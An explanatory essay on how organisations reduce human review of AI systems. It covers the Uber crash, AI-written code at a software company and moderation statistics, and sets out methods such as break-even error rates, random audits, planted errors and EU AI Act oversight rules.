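The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, but the NTSB did not list the removal of the second operator as a separate cause. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar might have interfered with the test system's. Because several safeguards were missing at once, this crash can't show how much a second operator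 would have reduced the risk.

Uber could have learned more about its operators' attention before the crash. Its cameras filmed them, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy. But supervisors checked the videos infrequently, usually after someone had reported a problem, and recorded only the checks that found a violation. Uber therefore didn't know how many videos they had watched and couldn't calculate how common phone use was. The operator in the crash had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

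When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car again. It also limited the cars to 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop, installed cameras that alerted supervisors when a driver looked away, and changed how the system tracked pedestrians. Any later improvement in safety would therefore be weak evidence of the second operator's effect.

### A company that doubled its output of code

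Few organisations that cut review have a fatal accident or a randomised trial to draw attention to the results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a more ordinary case, using a software company's internal records. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it becomes part of the code.

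The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, the average active developer was producing 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

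| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests in total than before. If the shares in the table apply to the growth in volume, then for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. The number that someone reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number with written comments rose from 39 to 65, but the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to 99. A manager who looked only at reviewers' workloads would have seen the increase in review but not the ninefold increase in unreviewed code.

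The figure behind this change was an output target, which does not measure how often the code is correct. The researchers attribute the shift to there being more code than people had time to review. Delays support this explanation. At the peak in 2025, one pull request in ten took more than about 66 hours from start to finish. The overall delay then fell, but pull requests that received written comments still took longer than before the increase. The company had saved time by letting more code bypass human reviewers, and late in the study it began to approve some changes automatically.

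### Code that nobody reverted

If the missing reviews had been catching serious mistakes, developers should have had to undo more changes afterwards. The share of pull requests that were reverts (pull requests that undo an earlier one) fell slightly across the company. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

A defect leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, so the revert rate can stay the same while more defects go undiscovered. Suppose 4% of changes contain a serious defect and developers find and revert half of those changes, which gives a revert rate of 2%. If the share with defects rises to 5% and developers, who now read less of the code, find only 40% of them, the revert rate is still 2%. The share of changes with undiscovered defects, however, has risen from 2% to 3%.

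The extra defects might also be too few to show up in the revert rate. The share of pull requests with a commented human review fell by 18 percentage points. If one in twenty of those reviews would have prevented a serious defect, losing them would let serious defects into another 0.9% of the company's pull requests. If a third of those defects led to reverts, the revert rate would rise by only 0.3 percentage points, which ordinary changes in the kind of work could hide.

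Developers can also repair a defect without undoing the change that caused it. The study estimates that by April 2026, AI use had increased each developer's bug fixes 2.6-fold, all pull requests 1.8-fold and reverts 1.4-fold. The extra fixes may have repaired old problems that nobody had had time for or new ones that AI had introduced, but the records don't show which.

He and colleagues looked for signs of new problems by checking whether developers fixed bugs soon after merging AI-authored code. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code within a week, but they were also more likely to add a feature there, which suggests that they were simply busier. The two increases differed by 0.3 percentage points, and the p-value of 0.78 suggests that the true difference could be about two points in either direction. The test also missed fixes by other developers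 and any problem that took more than two weeks to appear.

The study found that AI-authored pull requests were about seven percentage points less likely than others to be reverts. This means that the company seldom labelled a revert as AI-authored. The figure does not measure how often developers reverted code written by AI.

Flat revert rates therefore make it unlikely that the company suffered many obvious failures. They can't show that the remaining reviews were as good as before, or that the code will be as easy to maintain. The rates could also have stayed flat because the lost reviews had been catching very little, in which case the company was right to drop them. To find out, the company could have had people carefully review a random sample of the unreviewed changes and count the defects.

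Public code shows a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 224 organisations that develop AI software in the open. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, a rate that hardly changed from early 2024. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The opposite was true when people worked without AI.

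### When a figure counts the machine's share of the work

The software company could truthfully have announced that AI reviewed 84% of its pull requests. This figure could mislead readers about the quality of the reviews, because a tool that approved every change it saw would achieve the same percentage.

Social media platforms can report a similar figure for content moderation, the share of removed posts that machines took down without human help. If machines remove 9,000 posts in a month and moderators remove another 1,000, the share is 90%. The table shows two ways it could rise to 95%.

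| | Removed by machines | Removed by moderators | Machines' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Fewer moderators find half as many posts | 9,000 | 500 | 95% |
| Machines also remove 9,000 harmless posts | 18,000 | 1,000 | 95% |

In the second row, the machines are no better than before and 500 more harmful posts stay online. In the third, half of the posts the machines remove are harmless. The figure counts wrongful removals as successes and leaves out harmful posts that nobody finds. It also rises automatically when a platform cuts its moderators, so a manager who cited it to justify a cut could cite an even higher one afterwards.

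The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to break down by language, in their transparency reports, both the accuracy indicators for automated moderation and the number of human moderators. This breakdown is more useful for staffing decisions than an average, which can hide low accuracy in some languages, just as the 97% figure hid the hard claims. A platform that relied on the average might cut moderators in the languages where it needs them.

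With several years of reports, a researcher could compare accuracy between languages where a platform had cut moderators and languages where it hadn't. But the comparison would work only if the platform's measure of accuracy didn't depend on how many moderators it had. If moderators find the system's errors by re-checking its decisions, fewer moderators will find fewer errors, and accuracy will seem to improve in the languages with the deepest cuts.

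### High figures or high costs

Each of the three organisations with detailed records had a reason to save people's time that was unrelated to a high accuracy figure.

| | Figure that existed | How it entered the decision | Pressure on people's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Risk score for each scan | Set the number of readers | Shortage of radiologists |
| Uber | Miles between takeovers | Not among Uber's stated reasons | Plan to run more test cars |
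| Software company | Pull requests merged per engineer | Target for output, not accuracy | Twice the load per reviewer |

Higher review costs alone can lead an organisation to cut human review, as one might expect overconfidence in the system to do. Suppose the claims office's workload triples and its reviewers have to work overtime, so that a check costs $8 instead of $4. The break-even error rate rises from 5% to 10%. Claims with a 7% error rate are then no longer worth checking, although the system and its stated accuracy have not changed. Better AI systems also tend to have higher accuracy figures and produce more output to check, so review could fall as the figures rise even if no manager looked at them.

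Managers' own explanations don't reliably show whether an accuracy figure led them to reduce human review. A manager who has already decided to save money may cite a high accuracy figure because it sounds better than a budget cut. Managers at Uber may have been influenced by a belief that the cars were improving, but not mentioned it to investigators. Even in breast screening, where there is good evidence for less human reading of scans, the researchers' case for using AI refers to staff shortages. ecancer reports that they think their findings could justify adopting it, particularly where health professionals are in short supply.

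Comparing which work loses its reviewers is a better way to separate the two explanations. If people check less because they trust AI, review should fall mainly for AI's work, whereas a shortage of time should reduce review of other work too. At the software company, AI-authored pull requests were about as likely to receive human review as others by the same developer in the same month, after allowing for size. This fits a shortage of time better than particular trust in AI-written code. It is less clear whether the company had come to trust its automated reviewers, which checked both kinds of code.

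Part of the difference in review between AI-assisted and ordinary open-source pull requests reflects who uses AI most, because those people already received less review. Review of ordinary pull requests held steady while AI-assisted ones received less, which seems to support trust as an explanation, but the gap disappeared when *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* weighted the results by contributor. The lowest review rates were for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", a name that suggests they run many AI agents at once. Across all the projects, their review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-assisted pull requests.

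It is also hard to tell from such cases how often less review does harm. The public knows why Uber removed its second operator because someone died and the NTSB investigated. A company that made the same change without an accident would have had no reason to explain it. Researchers can study only companies that share their records. The software company was unusual in giving its developers unlimited access to AI tools.

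A correction to a published figure would give a cleaner test. Suppose a supplier discovers a fault in its test and lowers a system's stated accuracy from 97% to 94%, without changing the system or its price. Its customers keep the same workloads and reviewers. If offices that have heard about the correction start checking more claims than offices that haven't, the new figure is the likely cause, although some customers may also have lost confidence in the supplier. He et al. used a similar comparison to estimate how AI affected output, relying on the different times at which developers began using it. METR has made a correction of this kind, lowering its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and a researcher with access to customers' review records could track how they responded.

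## Reporting performance and setting review levels

Managers have to set review levels before anyone runs such a test. The evidence so far supports six steps, some more firmly than others.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Fix the break-even error rate before seeing the performance figure | Calculation for the rate, judgement for the order |
| Report results by kind of case | Calculation, with limited support from experiments |
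| Set a review rate for each kind | Calculation, and the MASAI screening trial |
| Audit a random sample of what nobody reviews | Calculation |
| Insert known errors to measure what reviewers catch | Established testing practice, and judgement |
| Write down what will bring reviewers back | Judgement, and observational evidence that unused skills fade |

### Fix the threshold first

The break-even error rate in the claims office is 5%. The manager can estimate every input to that rate before she knows how accurate the system is.

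If a manager sees "97% accurate" before estimating the harm from a wrong decision, she may choose an estimate that supports the staffing she already wants. Raising the estimate from $100 to $250 per wrong decision would justify checking every claim. Writing the estimate down before seeing the accuracy figure makes it harder to adjust later. No known experiment has tested whether managers who do this choose better review levels.

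*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tests how a stated error rate affects how much an AI reviewer checks. The model checked AI-written briefs against companies' official filings, and its instructions set out the costs of checking and of missing an error. When it knew the drafter's true error rate, it switched from not checking to checking near the rate at which checking broke even. When the stated rate was a tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The result doesn't show how people would behave, but it does show that an understated error rate can lead a reviewer who follows the break-even rule to miss errors.

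### Report results by kind of case

A useful report on the claims system needs only two rows. The counts come from the 1,000-claim test described earlier, except those in the last column, which are invented for illustration.

| Kind of claim | Tested | Wrong | Error rate (95% interval) | Worst type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 9 | 1% (0.5% to 1.9%) | Valid claim refused: 2 |
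| Hard | 100 | 21 | 21% (14% to 30%) | Fraudulent claim paid: 6 |

One interval lies entirely below 5% and the other entirely above it, so the manager can decide without a larger test, provided the average error does $100 of harm.

The last column shows when that assumption might fail. Suppose each wrongly refused claim does $2,000 of harm and the other seven routine errors do $100 each. A $4 check would then prevent about $4.18 of harm on the average routine claim, so reading all 9,000 would be barely worth the cost. But with only two wrongful refusals in the test, their true rate could be anywhere from about one in 1,600 to one in 120, so the manager should ask for more routine test cases before she hires anyone. The rest of the example keeps the average harm at $100.

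The arithmetic supports reporting a breakdown of accuracy more strongly than the experiments do. Cabrera and colleagues found little clear benefit from a breakdown, but their participants had to judge every case, while a manager can use one to decide which cases people review.

### Set a review rate for each kind

The manager can now have reviewers check all 1,000 hard claims and a random 300 of the routine ones. At four minutes a check, this takes about 87 hours a month, compared with 667 hours to check every claim.

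| Plan | Checks | Hours | Errors caught | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 10,000 | 667 | 240 | −$16,000 |
| Check hard claims and 300 routine ones | 1,300 | 87 | 170 | +$11,840 |
| Check a random 1,300 claims | 1,300 | 87 | 31 | −$2,080 |

The last two plans have the same overall review rate, 13%, and need the same staff. An office that reported only that rate would hide the difference between them.

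Checking everything takes four or five reviewers, and the recommended plan takes less than one, if each reviewer can spend 150 hours a month on checks. The office should still keep at least two trained reviewers so that checking doesn't stop when one is ill.

The manager must also decide how thorough the checks should be. In Lijo's model, reviewers keep checking until another minute would cost more than it is likely to save. The share of wrong decisions left after review then stays the same as the system improves, until checking is no longer worthwhile. With the diminishing returns assumed earlier, that share is 2.5%. When the system is wrong on 21% of hard claims, the best check costs about $5.30 per claim. If the supplier cut the error rate to 10%, it would cost about $3.50. The improvement would save reviewers' time, but just as many wrong decisions on hard claims would reach customers.

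As in the earlier models, overrating a system costs more than underrating it, and Lijo derives a formula for the loss. If a reviewer thinks the true rate is m times lower than it is, but still finds some checking worthwhile, her loss per claim is

average cost of finding an error that is there × (m − 1 − ln m).

The average cost of finding an error is $2.50 in this example. A reviewer who underestimates the error rate on hard claims by a factor of four checks too briefly and loses about $4.03 per claim. One who overestimates it by the same factor checks too long and loses about $1.59 per claim. So when a figure for hard claims is doubtful, it is safer to assume that the system is worse than reported.

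If the system gives a confidence score with each output, the office can let results adjust the amount of review. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, propose a rule for this. People check every output with confidence below a threshold, plus a random few of the rest. Each error they find moves the threshold by

η × (1 − π − α) ÷ π,

where π is the chance that the output had of being checked, α is the share of the system's errors that the office will tolerate leaving unchecked, and η controls the speed of adjustment. A positive result raises the threshold and sends more outputs to reviewers.

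The claims plan leaves about 30% of errors unchecked, so α is 0.3. An error on a hard claim, where π is 1, lowers the threshold by 0.3η. An error on a routine claim, where π is 1/30, raises it by 20η, because each routine error in the sample represents about 30 in the whole group. In a normal month, about 210 errors on hard claims lower the threshold by 63η and three errors on routine claims raise it by 60η, so the threshold hardly changes. If routine errors tripled, the sample would contain nine of them, which would raise the threshold by 180η.

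Gibbs and colleagues prove that, as errors accumulate, the share of them left unchecked approaches α even if the confidence scores are poor, though poor scores mean more checking. The proof assumes that people correct every error they check. Reviewers in the claims office miss a fifth of the errors they check, so if about 30% of errors go unchecked, 43% get through.

### Audit what nobody reviews

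At a 1% error rate, the 300 audited routine claims contain three errors on average, and reviewers find two or three of them. If the rate rises to 3%, the claims contain nine errors on average, and reviewers find about seven.

The claims manager can't treat a single error as an alarm, because reviewers will find at least one in 91% of normal months. A single-error alarm suits work in which any failure deserves attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure when a quarter of audits would fail. To detect a change in a low error rate, the manager needs to choose how many errors should raise an alarm. The table shows how often three thresholds would raise an alarm in a given month.

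| Alarm at | True error rate 1% | True error rate 3% | True error rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 errors found | 10% | 85% | 99% |
| 6 errors found | 3.5% | 73% | 98% |
| 7 errors found | 1% | 58% | 96% |

If six detected errors trigger the alarm, the audit has a 73% chance of revealing a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3% in the first month and a 93% chance of doing so within two. It also has a 35% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year when the error rate hasn't changed. If reviewers found every error instead of 80%, the chance of detecting the rise in the first month would be 89%, but false alarms would also be more common.

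An error rate of 3% is still below the break-even rate, because checking all 9,000 routine claims would cost $36,000 and prevent only $21,600 of harm. The manager should therefore respond to an alarm by looking for what the errors have in common. Suppose a new type of policy accounts for 5% of routine claims, and the system is wrong on 41% of those. That would raise the routine error rate from 1% to 3%, and about five of the seven errors found would involve the new policy. Checking only those 450 claims would cost $1,800 and prevent almost $14,800 of harm.

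Checking some unflagged cases also makes an office less dependent on what an AI system flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in the US food assistance programme. When people reviewed only the cases that the AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions met the study's target if the AI flagged every detectable error, and 17 met it if the AI flagged 60% of them. When people also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, the number fell only from 27 to 25.

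The office needs good records to learn from its audits. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI companies take random samples of AI-generated work and record what review each item had, what defects it contained, how serious they were and when someone found them. A claims office that did this would have to compare claims of similar difficulty. It sends the hard claims to reviewers, so its reviewed claims would contain more errors than its unreviewed ones.

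### Insert known errors

The example so far assumes that reviewers catch 80% of errors. To measure the true share, the office can plant known errors among the claims reviewers read. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend planting them in cases that have been verified by other means, and also counting how often reviewers object to sound cases. Without the second count, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

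They combine the two counts in a standard measure of how well someone distinguishes errors from sound work:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct decisions changed).

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. The table compares two hypothetical reviewers.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 80% | 95% |
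| Correct decisions changed | 1% | 30% |
| d′ | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| Errors corrected in 1,000 hard claims | 168 | 200 |
| Correct decisions spoiled in the same claims | 8 | 237 |

Reviewer B catches more planted errors but leaves the office with more wrong decisions than if nobody had checked.

Testing reviewers on 100 planted errors and 100 sound claims takes about 13 hours at four minutes per claim. If reviewers catch 80 of the errors, the 95% interval for their true catch rate is 71% to 87%, which puts the break-even error rate between 4.6% and 5.6%. The plan would be the same anywhere in that range.

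Planted errors can easily be too obvious. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers with 100 errors inserted into scientific papers. The first set was so basic that AI models immediately reached the top of the scale. Making harder errors required deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers calculated a key measure. The equivalent in a claims file would be a missing receipt instead of an impossible date. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses subtle, clear and blatant errors, and puts only a few in each copy of a paper so that the copy resembles a real paper.

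Twenty planted errors a month would hardly stand out among 1,000 hard claims that already contain 210 natural errors. In the routine audit, which normally contains three errors, they would make errors almost eight times as common, which might make reviewers more alert than usual. The office must also correct every planted error before the decision reaches a customer.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that when reviewers miss planted errors, they could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. It also warns that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to judge employees. Reviewers who expect that may concentrate on spotting the planted errors.

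### Write down what will bring reviewers back

Before reducing review, the manager should decide which results will require restoring it and who will act on them. The claims office's list might look like this.

| What happens | What the office does |
|---|---|
| The monthly audit finds six or more errors | Looks for a common cause and audits another 300 claims |
| Reviewers find errors in more than 4% of one kind of claim | Checks every claim of that kind |
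| Reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted errors | Retrains them and recalculates the break-even rate |
| The supplier changes the system | Asks for new test results by kind of claim |

The second trigger is set at 4% instead of 5% because reviewers who miss a fifth of errors will measure an error rate of only 4% when the true rate is 5%. This trigger should apply only when the audit includes enough claims of that kind to give a reasonable estimate. The "half" in the third row is a judgement, and an office handling more serious decisions might choose a higher figure.

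These triggers are useful only if people can still do the reviews. Gan and Gan cite a study in which doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so differences in patients or effort may explain part of the drop.

In Gan and Gan's model, a better automated checker can leave an organisation less prepared for its failure. In an illustrative calculation, a less informative checker and its human users together detect 86.8% of errors, and the people still detect 75.0% when the checker first fails. With a much more informative checker, the two together detect 99.3%, but the organisation stops giving people routine practice, and they detect only 21.5% when the checker fails. Some regulators already guard against this problem. In the United States, licensed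 reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to remain active.

Training reviewers after an alarm takes time. Suppose the claims office would need five reviewers to check everything, one trained reviewer in ten leaves or gets out of practice each month, and new reviewers take four months to become useful. To have five throughout those four months, the office must start with seven trained reviewers, because 5 ÷ 0.9³ is about 6.9. They can do other work until an alarm, as long as they regularly read some claims without help.

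### Let people and the system decide separately

A reviewer who sees the system's answer may give it too much or too little weight because of what she has heard about its accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* examines a procedure that avoids this, called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system each decide a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands; otherwise a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, decides.

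The researchers calculated what the procedure would have produced on existing data, rather than running it live. They used ten data sets, with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In all ten, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3).

The gain came from how the two methods resolved disagreements between the first person and the system.

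| | People who saw the advice | Second person in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the system when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Rejected the system's answer when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |

The second person was worse at rejecting wrong answers because people and systems tended to make mistakes on the same cases. Compared with showing people the AI's advice, the tree was about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong and about 10 points more accurate when it was right. The tree was more accurate overall because the systems were right 77% of the time. It would be a poor choice for the kinds of cases a system usually gets wrong.

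The researchers also compared the tree with 16 versions of AI advice that included explanations or other extra information. The tree did clearly better than 11 of them and worse than three. In one of those three, people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine saw the system's answer and its stated accuracy, and they scored six points higher than the tree. The system was right 87% of the time and people alone only 51%, so people did better by following the system. The tree often left the final decision to someone who did little better than chance. A headline figure can therefore be more useful than a second opinion when people are much worse at the task than the system.

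The tree needs between 1.20 and 1.49 people per case, depending on how often the first person and the system disagree. Suppose claims reviewers working alone are right on 95% of hard claims and their mistakes are unrelated to the system's. For 1,000 hard claims, the office would need about 1,239 human decisions, and 97.8% of the final decisions would be right. Ordinary review gets 95.8% right, so the tree would prevent about 20 more errors, saving roughly $2,000. That saving covers the extra review cost only if an independent decision costs less than about $4.80, compared with $4 for a check. Deciding a claim from scratch probably costs more than that, so the tree makes more sense where errors do greater harm. The manager would still need error rates by kind of claim to know where to use it.

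### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets rules for systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Three of its articles cover the information and oversight discussed here.

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 13 | Instructions for use that give the expected accuracy, the metrics used, known circumstances that could affect it and, when appropriate, performance for the specific people or groups on whom the system is meant to be used |
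| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes enabling them to stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs and override them |
| 15 | An appropriate and consistent level of accuracy, with the levels and metrics declared in the instructions |

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

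The three articles set no minimum accuracy and do not require suppliers to report uncertainty intervals or the number of test cases. A supplier could report accuracy by age and sex, as Article 13 may require, and still not report it separately for routine and hard claims. The duty to describe circumstances that affect accuracy might cover hard claims, but the Act lets the supplier decide how to describe them.

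The Act gives even less detail about staffing. It requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, but sets no general review rate or number of reviewers. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for purposes such as policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how those people should maintain their competence once AI does the routine work.

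The claims office may not have to follow these articles, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not claims handling.

### Whether detail overwhelms people

A manager might object that busy staff can't use tables of counts and intervals. Price's drug-plan experiment gives this objection some support, because displaying a system's confidence did not help. The objection is stronger for AI agents that carry out long tasks, because their overseers may also have to follow plans, tool use and pages of intermediate output. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them.

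Reviewers don't need to see everything the manager uses to set review rates. She reads the breakdown by kind of claim when she chooses or revises the plan, and the reviewers receive a queue that already contains the right claims. A short note, such as "the system often misreads claims with two insurers", can appear beside the claims it concerns. The breakdown needs only one row for each different review decision. If two kinds of claim would have the same review rate and the same kind of check, the supplier can combine them, which also gives a more reliable estimate than two small groups.

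Checking every output can be harder on people than reading a summary of where a system fails. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops with four groups of three people from computer science and psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check the marks that an AI system had given to 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as using the system's strengths and weaknesses to look for marks that students didn't deserve. They also wanted to know more about what the system could do and how it reached its decisions. The workshops are better evidence of what overseers want than of what helps them catch errors.

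### Whether reviewers who defer are worth having

A second objection is that more reviewers won't help if they accept whatever the system says. This is correct, and the break-even rule accounts for it by including the catch rate. On the hard claims, reviewers who catch fewer than about 19% of errors cost more than they save, so hiring more of them would increase the loss.

Even good reviewers add less when others have already checked the same work. The first reviewer corrects 168 of the 210 errors in the hard claims, leaving 42 among the 832 claims she passed. A second reviewer who also caught 80% of errors would cost $3,328 and prevent $3,360 of harm, a gain of $32. If the second reviewer tended to miss the same errors as the first, or trusted that the first had found them, the second check would lose money.

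Organisations may tell reviewers about automation bias to comply with Article 14, but this is unlikely to be enough. A one-sentence warning helped in Vicente and Matute's experiment, but anyone who looked carefully at the task could see the right answer. An earlier review of automation research, cited by Gan and Gan, concluded that training and instructions had not prevented the bias.

Changing how reviewers work may help more. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own view before seeing the system's, limiting long sessions, and not assigning approval to people who benefit when an output passes. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each case while their approval rate stays the same. Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and the paper does not test them together. Recording a view first can also make people stubborn.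 In the ten data sets used to study the hybrid confirmation tree, people whose answer differed from correct AI advice kept their own answer about two-thirds of the time. An office that changes its procedure should therefore plant errors before and after the change, and count both the errors reviewers catch and the correct decisions they overturn.
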